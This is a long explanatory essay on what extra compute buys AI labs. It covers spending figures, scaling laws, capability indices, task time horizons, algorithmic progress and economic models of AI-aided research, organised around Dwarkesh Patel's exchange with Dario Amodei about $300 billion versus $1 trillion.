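# Returns to AI research compute: what more compute buys, how the gains could compound, and why labs buy so much

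## What does a lab get when it buys more compute?

Compute is the computing power that companies use to build and run AI models. People measure it in arithmetic operations, chips, gigawatts of data centre capacity or dollars a year. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called labs. They use part of their compute to answer customers' requests. The rest goes to research: trial runs, training new models, and running AI systems that do some of the research.

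Labs' spending on compute has grown quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times its 2024 spending, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The $50 billion figure comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, money and training runs behind AI.

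People disagree about how much a lab would gain from several times more compute. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed the question with Anthropic's chief executive in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei had a hunch that AI systems equal to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic was not buying far more compute. He argued that if customers were slow to pay for the geniuses, the lab could use them for AI research. Amodei asked whether there is substantially more to gain from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," said Patel. Amodei granted only "some gain" and warned that a lab buying a trillion could go bankrupt if its revenue came a year late.

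Both sums are far above what any lab pays now. $300 billion is six times OpenAI's commitment for 2026 and about forty times what Anthropic spent in 2025. But $1 trillion is only 3.3 times $300 billion, and OpenAI's budget is growing by nearly that factor in a single year. So the two men were in effect arguing about whether one more year's growth at the recent pace is worth having early, when a rival might have it too.

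### Three claims in one exchange

Patel and Amodei were talking about at least three things at once, and a reader can accept any of them while rejecting the others.

More compute makes better models. Amodei has firmly held this view since 2017, when he wrote an internal document arguing that raw compute, data and a few other basics matter far more than clever techniques. He also says the improvement is log-linear, meaning that each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same fixed amount to the result. His doubt about the trillion follows from this. He told Patel that once a lab already spends $50 billion a year on research, a further dollar is worth much less to it. Patel replied that diminishing returns on a genius could still be quite high, and he has a point, since a log-linear curve determines how fast the returns fall but not how large they were to begin with.

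Patel started from the argument that AI-aided research compounds, because better models do better research and that research produces better models. If this loop is strong enough, the extra $700 billion buys a higher rate of improvement, and the gap between the two labs widens over time. Amodei asked his question in reply to this argument, but neither his question nor the answers that followed settled how strong the loop is.

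A lab's models compete with other labs' models, so buying more compute can be worth the money if it keeps a rival from pulling ahead, even when the same purchase would look wasteful for a lab without competitors. Patel's remark "if your competitor is buying a trillion" is an example of this reasoning, which does not assume that returns to compute are large.

A lab can hold both the compounding claim and the competitive claim. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the prospectus that Anthropic published before offering shares to the public. On his reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company is supposed to list what could go wrong in its prospectus, so the warning is somewhat weaker evidence of what Anthropic expects.

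### Disproportionate in what unit?

"Substantially more" and "disproportionate" have no meaning until someone names the unit. A toy case makes this plain; the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that each doubling of compute adds 4 points to a model's score on some benchmark, and that a lab spending $300 billion has a model that scores 150. If the lab spent $1 trillion instead, it would get 1.74 more doublings, and its model would score about 7 points higher. The score would rise by less than 5% for 233% more money, which seems like a very poor return.

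The same two models can also be compared by the length of task they can finish, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. If every 4 points doubles that length, the richer lab's model handles tasks 3.3 times as long, exactly in proportion to the money spent. If every 2 points doubles it, the tasks are 11 times as long, so task length grows much faster than spending. The models and the compute are the same in all of these cases.

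Gains from compute could also be measured in research speed, revenue or rank among rivals. Revenue depends on what customers will pay for, which may have little to do with benchmark scores. A seven-point gain might mean nothing to a customer who wants emails summarised but a great deal to one who wants a working compiler. Rank also depends on what rivals do. If two labs both triple their compute, neither moves in the ranking, even if their models improve, but if only one does, a small gain in points could move it from third place to first.

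Epoch AI expresses each lab's compute as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Its median estimates for December 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million. On the medians, the lab with the most compute had 2.8 times as much as the lab in fifth place. A rival with 3.3 times a lab's compute would therefore have a larger lead over it than first place had over fifth.

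Amodei and Patel therefore disagree less than it sounds. Amodei's "some gain" is a sensible answer if the gain is measured in points on a log-linear curve, and Patel's "yes" is sensible if it is measured by rank. They might still disagree about which measure a lab should use when deciding whether to buy more compute.

### Diminishing, constant and increasing returns

Economists compare gains across units with a quantity called elasticity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the percentage change in an output that a one percent change in an input causes while the other inputs stay fixed. For an output Y and an input X,

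ε = ∂ log Y / ∂ log X.

If output is a simple power of the input, Y = Xᵃ, the elasticity equals the exponent *a* everywhere. An elasticity below 1 means diminishing returns, so 1% more compute brings less than 1% more output. An elasticity of 1 means constant returns, and one above 1 means increasing returns, where a larger buyer gets a more than proportional gain. Here is the arithmetic for the two purchases in Amodei's question.

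| Elasticity of output to compute | Output at $1 trillion, as a multiple of output at $300 billion | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | diminishing |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | diminishing |
| 1.0 | 3.3 | constant |
| 1.2 | 4.2 | increasing |

Log-linear returns are worse than those in any row of the table. If Y = c + b log X, with natural logarithms, the elasticity is b/Y, which shrinks as the output grows. In the toy case above, with 4 points per doubling and a score of 150, it is about 0.04. Task length in the same case has an elasticity of 1 or 2, depending on how many points it takes to double the task length. An elasticity applies to one particular input and output, so a figure for benchmark points is little guide to task length or revenue until someone has measured how those are connected.

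The condition that other inputs stay fixed also matters. A lab that triples its chips but keeps the same staff has more chips per researcher, and at some point the researchers run out of experiments worth running. If the lab also triples its staff and data, it may do much better, but not because of compute alone. Much of the disagreement about returns to compute arises because people hold different inputs constant without saying so.

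Cunningham and colleagues also apply elasticity to feedback, where the input is the current level of the technology and the output is the pace at which researchers improve it. If nobody adds more people or machines, growth fades when this elasticity is below 1, stays steady at exactly 1, and keeps speeding up above 1. This elasticity is different from the one in the table, so a single purchase of compute can have diminishing returns even while the feedback loop accelerates, and the reverse is also possible.

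### Training, experiments and inference

A lab uses compute for several kinds of work. A team that wants to know whether a new mixture of training data helps might train twenty small models on different mixtures and then discard them, which uses experimental compute. It then trains one large model for release on the best mixture, which uses training compute. The finished model answers customers' questions and writes code for the lab's own engineers. Running it for either purpose uses inference compute. All of this except the compute used to answer customers counts as research compute, because it goes into making the next model better.

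The twenty discarded models increase algorithmic efficiency, not the size of the released model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute a lab needs to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the lab needs half as much. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026 researchers needed about 700 times less training compute to match the accuracy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in predicting text. Efficiency by this measure grew roughly 2.5 times a year for seven years. The measure is narrow, as they acknowledge, because people now want models to do far more than predict text at GPT-2's level.

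Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a lab doubles the compute in a training run and has meanwhile found methods that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. The two factors don't always rise together. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute with each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models until GPT-5, which used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Judging progress by training compute alone would therefore make GPT-5 look like a step backwards.

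A lab with more compute can either train a larger model with the methods it has or run more experiments to find better methods.

### Where the compute goes now

Labs have mostly used their research compute for experiments. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024, based on press reports of figures the company had shown investors. Epoch also estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the versions OpenAI released or announced. For GPT-4.5, the largest of the models, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With values nearer the middle of those ranges, such as 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour, the run would cost about $346 million. Epoch put the cost of all the final runs together at about $500 million, a tenth of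 the research total.

This estimate relies on uncertain figures. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. They also reported part of the research spending as $1 billion of amortisation spread over "multiple years", which Epoch took to mean two. If the period was longer, the research total would be larger and the final runs' share even smaller.

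In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked for data from other companies, since one company in one year could be a fluke. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed their research compute spending to list their shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
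|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The pattern holds even though the companies' budgets differ more than twentyfold. The rest of the money paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text that models generate), tests of ideas, and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, which is somewhat too low. The percentages are also shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the actual operations is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments due to failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

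Denain and Wu argue that if most of the cost of a model is finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the leader can reproduce the result for much less. A follower would then spend relatively more on final runs and less on exploration. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. To the extent that followers can learn from the leader in this way, rivals get part of what the trillion-dollar lab pays for.

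The division between customers and research varies more. On the figures above, roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending went to inference in 2024, and Epoch AI puts the 2025 split at about even. Anthropic has moved the other way, towards research. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* attributes $2.38 billion of this to serving paying customers, or at most 27%, down from at most 44%. Free users may account for another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

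The outlet calculated this split itself, since Anthropic describes its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides it. The split may also be out of date. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, so compute cost more in the third quarter alone than in the first half.

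Still, the first-half split seems inconsistent with what Amodei told Patel, which was that a lab chooses how much compute to buy and customer demand then determines how much is left for research. Anthropic states in the filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. If demand had determined the split, Anthropic would have moved chips from research to paying customers. It kept about two-thirds for itself, presumably because its managers thought research was worth more than the sales they were turning away. Some of its chips may also suit one kind of work better than the other.

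Suppose, very roughly, that these proportions held at the scale of Amodei's question, with two-thirds of compute going to research and a tenth of that to final training runs. The lab with $300 billion would spend $20 billion on final runs, and the lab with $1 trillion would spend $67 billion. Of the extra $700 billion, $47 billion would go to larger training runs, about $233 billion to serving customers and $420 billion to the rest of research. No lab has operated at anything like this size, and the shares could shift a great deal. If they held, the log-linear curve that Amodei relies on would apply directly to only about 7% of the additional money. The value of the $420 billion would depend on how much algorithmic efficiency the lab gained from more experiments and more AI systems doing research. Outsiders cannot yet say how labs divide research compute between those two uses, and Cunningham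 and colleagues found no data on the share that goes to running models as researchers.

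## How much more capable does a model become with more training compute?

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and a number called the loss measures how badly they predict. Loss falls as training compute rises, so regularly that researchers can write the relation as a formula, called a scaling law, and estimate how well a model will predict before anyone trains it. The best-known formula comes from work on a 2022 model named Chinchilla. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reproduce it with its constants. For a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one), the loss is

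L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

No amount of compute removes the 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so a lab with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. If it chooses well, the formula reduces to

L = 1.69 + (5.4 × 10¹⁹ / T)^0.154,

where T is training compute in operations.

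The diminishing returns come from the small exponent. If the lab with $1 trillion puts 3.33 times as much compute into its best model as the lab with $300 billion, the removable part of the loss is 17% lower. If the smaller run used 10²⁶ operations, total loss would fall from 1.80 to 1.78. Halving the removable part would take about 90 times the compute. The exponent also depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 in their own experiments. At that value, 3.33 times the compute lowers the removable part by only 11%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute.

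Nobody buys a model for its loss, though, and a 1% fall could mean almost anything in practice.

### From loss to index points

Benchmarks are closer to what buyers care about, but any one of them covers a narrow range of difficulty. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models, and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that model *m* scores

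σ(α(C − D))

on a benchmark, where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Training compute appears nowhere in the fit, and yet the estimated capabilities rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. That is decent evidence for the log-linear returns that Amodei described to Patel.

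The capability scale is logarithmic. Under the S-curve, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e raised to the power α(C − D), so adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. When capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the odds therefore rise as a power of compute. Capability plotted against compute then flattens out, even though the odds may not.

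The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with a scale that is easier to read. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities. To estimate how fast the index rises with compute, Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch's data on many models to regress it on the natural logarithm of training compute. The slope was about 6.5 points, which is the gain from multiplying compute by 2.72. Each doubling therefore adds about 4.5 points, close to the 4 in the earlier invented example.

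Here is the running comparison as illustrative arithmetic:

6.5 × ln 3.33 ≈ 7.8 points.

Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 a year before then. At the newer rate, 7.8 points is roughly six months of progress. The calculation assumes that the richer lab's final training run grows in step with its whole budget and that both labs use the same methods.

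Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the index, so 1% more compute yields 6.5% more capability. These large increasing returns come from the exponential definition. The underlying curve is the same log-linear one, and on the index itself, 1% more compute raises a score of 150 by only about 0.04%.

### How far to trust the slope

A regression across models compares older models trained with little compute to newer ones trained with a lot. The newer models also had better methods and data, which probably account for some of the 6.5 points. Ho and colleagues faced the same problem when separating the effects of compute and algorithms, so they looked within families of models that share a training recipe. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's Llama series. The average slope was 0.168 units on their original scale, with a range of 0.12 to 0.20.

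On their scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If those are the two models that are 20 points apart on the index, one unit on the scale equals about 24 index points, and the slope within families is about 4 points instead of 6.5. The richer lab's model would then gain about 4.8 points, or four months of progress.

This lower slope may be too low. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text. The largest model therefore got more parameters but no more data, which is an inefficient use of extra compute according to the Chinchilla formula. A lab that increased both should gain more from the same compute. Llama 3.1 also has the lowest slope of the families, which Ho and colleagues found suspicious and could not explain. A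 slope between 4 and 6.5 seems a fair guess, but only a guess, because one estimate rests on three model families and the other on a confounded regression.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI announced that it was moving to a Bayesian method of calculating the index, so the September estimate of the slope is based on the older version.

### From points to hours

Another measure of capability is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. According to Ho and colleagues, METR saw signs that the doubling time had shortened to about four months in 2024.

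If the richer lab is six months ahead and horizons double every four months, its model is about 1.6 doublings ahead and can finish tasks three times as long. If horizons double every seven months, the lead is 0.9 doublings, and the tasks are 1.9 times as long. The richer lab uses 3.33 times the compute, so the gain is close to proportional in the first case and clearly less than proportional in the second.

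The lower result, however, pairs a slow trend with a fast one. The seven-month doubling time mostly describes the years when the index rose by 8 points a year. At that pace, 7.8 points took nearly twelve months, and twelve months at seven months per doubling again gives tasks about three times as long. Ho and colleagues also fitted time horizon directly to capability and found that

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

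which puts 7.8 index points at about 3.4 times the task length. So the slope of 6.5 implies roughly proportional returns in hours, provided that the two yardsticks keep moving together.

The fit between index scores and time horizons has a high R² of 0.85, but almost any two measures that rise over the years will correlate. Models released in 2025 had higher index scores and longer horizons than models from 2023, but they also differed in methods and data as well as compute. The correlation therefore doesn't show how much longer a model's time horizon would be if a lab changed only its compute. To estimate that, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families that each share a training recipe, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They measured time horizons for the Llama models on METR's tasks and inferred those of the Qwen models from benchmark scores. A 1% increase in training compute was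 associated with a time horizon about 0.45% longer.

| How the estimate connects compute to task length | Elasticity | Task length at 3.33 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of 6.5 points, 15 points a year, doubling every four months | 0.9 | 3.0 times |
| Slope of 6.5 points, 15 points a year, doubling every seven months | 0.5 | 1.9 times |
| Slope within Llama families, with the fitted link from capability to horizon | 0.6 | 2.1 times |
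| Horizons compared within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families | 0.45 | 1.7 times |

Both estimates from within model families are around two times or less. They are the better guide to the effect of compute alone, and they suggest diminishing returns when measured in hours too. But they come from open models from 2023 and 2024, which are much smaller and older than anything a lab with $300 billion would train.

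### Can a small gain in score be worth a lot?

The loss figures imply that a lab has to multiply its compute by 90 to halve a model's avoidable prediction errors, which makes scaling look like a very poor investment. The usual reply is that customers pay for finished work, which can depend heavily on small differences in accuracy.

As a toy example, suppose a task consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a 69-step task half the time. If its accuracy rises to 99.5%, it can complete a 138-step task half the time. The gain of half a percentage point doubles the length of task the model can handle because it halves the error rate.

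The example exaggerates because real models can notice a mistake and go back. It also doesn't show by itself that the extra compute is worth buying, because the Chinchilla exponent means that each halving of errors requires multiplying compute by the same large factor. Prediction errors are only loosely linked to failed steps, so the measured horizons are better evidence than either argument. They grew by a factor of between 1.7 and about 3 with 3.33 times the compute.

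The financial value of those gains is harder to estimate. A lab trains a model once and then sells it to all its customers, so the ability to do longer tasks can pay for a large training run if enough customers have long tasks to delegate. Sceptics of scaling therefore have a stronger argument when they object to the cost of each further gain than when they object to how small the gain looks on a chart.

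### Reinforcement learning

All these slopes describe how training mostly worked until 2024, when developers put nearly all of a model's compute into predicting text. Labs have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was worth as much as ten times more compute spent on text prediction, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

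GPT-5 shows how far methods can move a model off the curve. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a slope of 6.5 points would put it at a lower score. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it scored 2.65 against 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a lead of about 13 index points. The methods outweighed the difference in compute, and the resulting lead is larger than the whole gain that the richer lab gets from 3.33 times the compute.

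Outsiders can't check whether reinforcement learning has a dependable scaling law of its own. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues wrote that such laws "remain largely unpublished". The best indirect evidence is the faster rise of the index. Ho and colleagues found that capability grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, and every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the acceleration they found began some months before the first reasoning models, and their test is prone to false positives. In simulated data without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time.

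Epoch AI adds that the speed-up may be less general than it looks. Its measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks like these. A lab that used much of its extra compute for reinforcement learning might gain far more than 7.8 points on code and far less on work that only a person can judge.

### Algorithms that need scale

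Effective compute is based on the assumption that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, so one that halves it for a small model should also halve it for a huge one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it fails for the improvement that mattered most.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated, from hundreds of published models, that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find those gains by experiment. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but combining the improvements in a single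 model gave a factor of only 7.9. Even with generous allowances for things they had not tested, such as better data, the total stayed under 100.

The team found much of the missing gains when they varied the scale of training. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. Loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the fitted curves to the large training runs of 2023 gives a gap of 352 times. The team included further factors of 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule on how to divide compute between parameters and text, which also matters more at larger scale, and 2.6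 for everything else they counted. Together these multiply to about 3,360, which is much closer to 22,000 but still short of it.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as efficiency gains of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. The revised version of the study gives 2.1 times a year at the frontier. Its small-scale total, about 76 times in eleven years, is consistent with their small-scale figure.

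The frontier figure rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the team ran the final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, even when the curves still match the losses measured at small scale. The team also admits that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless write that the study shows "conclusively" that the standard model is wrong. That seems too strong for experiments this small that cover methods only up to 2023, although it would be surprising if the direction of the effect were wrong.

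In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues work out what extreme scale-dependence would mean. The usual model sets capability equal to A × T, with A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute. They replace it with

capability = min(A, T) × T.

If A is smaller than T, the formula matches the usual model, and better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² until the lab gets more compute, however much its algorithms improve. If a lab in that position bought 3.33 times the compute, and its algorithms were far enough ahead, its capability would rise 11-fold. Capability here behaves like effective compute, so at 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm the gain would be about 16 index points, twice the earlier figure.

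Nothing suggests that labs are at this extreme, but it shows how buying more compute could bring increasing returns without any help from AI researchers. A milder version might weaken the case for waiting and copying. Denain and Wu's follower can learn the leader's methods cheaply, but if those methods only help in runs as large as the leader's, they are less useful to a lab with a third of the compute.

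Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same finding. Labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. A researcher with no prospect of a giant training run has little reason to look for methods that need one and no way to check that they work. If compute stopped growing, the same researchers might try to get more out of small runs, as many academic groups already do. If this explanation is right, progress on fixed compute could be faster than we would expect from the past record, because that record reflects what labs were looking for.

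The historical data fit both explanations, but the two explanations lead to quite different expectations about a lab that cannot buy more chips. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought therefore considers the finding usable by either side in the argument over runaway progress. It is more confident about policy, and sees moderate evidence that attempts to restrain algorithmic progress will fail if compute keeps growing.

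### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the elasticity of 0.45 as part of a forecast of how time horizons would change if labs could no longer increase their compute as quickly as they have been.

Their model has two parts. Time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × T. Algorithmic efficiency improves as labs run experiments, at a rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is experimental compute, λ measures how much a larger experimental budget helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing λ/β times as fast. Suppose that training and experimental compute grow together at rate g. Then the horizon grows at

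γ × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where γ is the elasticity of task length to training compute. Every term is proportional to g, so if compute growth halves, the growth of time horizons halves with it.

This requires γ to stay constant as models get larger. In the Llama and Qwen data, a single slope accounts for about 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for models trained on too little text. The points flatten slightly at the top, which could mean returns are starting to fall.

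Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued. Month-long tasks at 80% reliability would come seven years later than on trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slower period. If returns are flattening, even week-long tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

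The dates deserve little weight, because they extend a seven-month doubling time that horizons may already have outpaced and depend on one company's spending plans from 2025. The size of the delays depends on the assumption that only experiments improve algorithms. In its original paper, METR expected limits on compute to slow time horizons "somewhat", with extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. Whitfill and colleagues' main model doesn't allow for that compensation, since algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. When they included human researchers, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. They state plainly that the model rules out AI systems that improve algorithms without needing more experiments.

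The same equations apply to the $1 trillion purchase, which is a one-time jump in compute rather than a change in its growth rate. The larger training run immediately lets the model complete tasks 1.7 times as long. If the lab also runs 3.33 times as many experiments, its algorithms gradually improve too, which raises task length further. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. Under these equations, that means task length eventually rises in proportion to compute, by a factor of 3.3. In the version with human researchers, it rises by a factor of about 2.1, using the values that Whitfill and colleagues quote for OpenAI and keeping the staff fixed.

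## How much faster does research go with more experiments and more AI researchers?

Under the rough split above, most of the extra $700 billion would pay for experiments and for AI systems that do research. Improving algorithms takes researchers as well as experiments, because someone has to think of the experiments, write the code and make sense of the results.

Economists therefore treat research effort as something a lab produces from two inputs. One is experimental compute, and the other is cognitive labour, meaning the thinking that human researchers or AI systems do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the pace of algorithmic progress as

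dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(E, L)^λ,

where A and E are algorithmic efficiency and experimental compute, as before, L is labour and θ is a constant. F turns the two inputs into an amount of effort. Compared with the equation in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, φ takes the place of 1 − β, and λ applies to all research effort instead of experiments alone.

### Twice the effort, less than twice the progress

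If a lab doubles both its researchers and its experimental compute, its research effort doubles and the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2^λ. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1, so the pace at most doubles. They call any shortfall from doubling a parallelisation penalty.

Duplicated work is one reason that doubling the number of research teams less than doubles progress. In a toy example where a field has ten promising ideas and each team independently picks one at random, five teams will test 4.1 different ideas on average, and ten teams will test 6.5. Doubling the teams therefore increases the number of ideas tested by a factor of 1.6, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.67. A well-run lab can coordinate its own teams to avoid some of this duplication, but it can't coordinate its rivals' teams.

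Some research steps also have to happen in sequence. If each project needs a month of thinking and then a month-long training run, and the next project depends on the result, doubling the staff might halve the thinking time. The run may still take a month, even with spare chips. Each project would then take a month and a half instead of two months, so research would go only 1.33 times as fast.

Nobody has a good measurement of λ for AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025) report in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that earlier statistical work put this exponent above 1, which would mean that duplication and waiting don't slow research at all. They consider this unrealistic and attribute it to limited data.

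Even a sensible value of λ gives strange results for very large inputs. At λ = 0.5, a million times the effort makes progress a thousand times faster from the first day. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. They describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell in which a sudden, large increase in effort can achieve only a limited amount at the current level of algorithmic efficiency. His version avoids this problem but is harder to estimate.

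### When one input runs short

If only compute or only the number of researchers grows, the speedup also depends on how well one can replace the other. Researchers with little compute can choose their experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models and stop failing runs early, but they still need some compute to find out whether an idea works. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other.

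The usual formula keeps σ constant, whatever the mix of inputs:

F(E, L) = (γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight on compute, and ρ is another way of writing the elasticity σ. A σ of 0.5 gives ρ = −1, and a σ of 0.7 gives ρ = −0.43. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = E^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

Give both inputs equal weight and measure them so that compute, labour and effort all start at 1. Now hold compute fixed and add labour without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and effort approaches a ceiling of

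(1/2)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table works this out for four values of σ, with the richer lab's purchase in the last column.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour | Effort with 3.33 times the compute and the same labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | about 500 | 1.8 |
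| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit | 1.8 |

When σ is above 1, there is no limit either. Just below 1, the ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ and rises a hundredfold between 0.7 and 0.9. Estimating what a million AI researchers could do on today's chips therefore requires a precise value for σ. σ hardly matters for the richer lab if it keeps the same researchers, because effort rises by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in every row.

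### What the richer lab gets

The equal weights are only a convenience, and Cunningham and colleagues show how to get better ones from a lab's accounts. A lab that wants the most research for its money shifts its budget until the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. At that point, the elasticity of research effort to compute equals compute's share of research spending.

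Ho and Whitfill apply this to OpenAI's 2024 budget, which lists $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, making compute's share 59%. The share rises to about 75% if they count only research staff, include that staff's equity and use a broader definition of research spending. With their central value of 67%, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives the richer lab 2.2 times the effort. Epoch AI later put research compute at $5 billion. With the same salaries, that would raise compute's share to 88% and the gain to 2.9 times.

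These shares depend on labs knowing what their inputs are worth, which they may not. One informal guess, based partly on poll questions, puts researchers with a tenth of the compute at about 2.5 times slower once they have adapted. That implies an elasticity of 0.4, at which 3.33 times the compute would make research only 1.6 times as fast.

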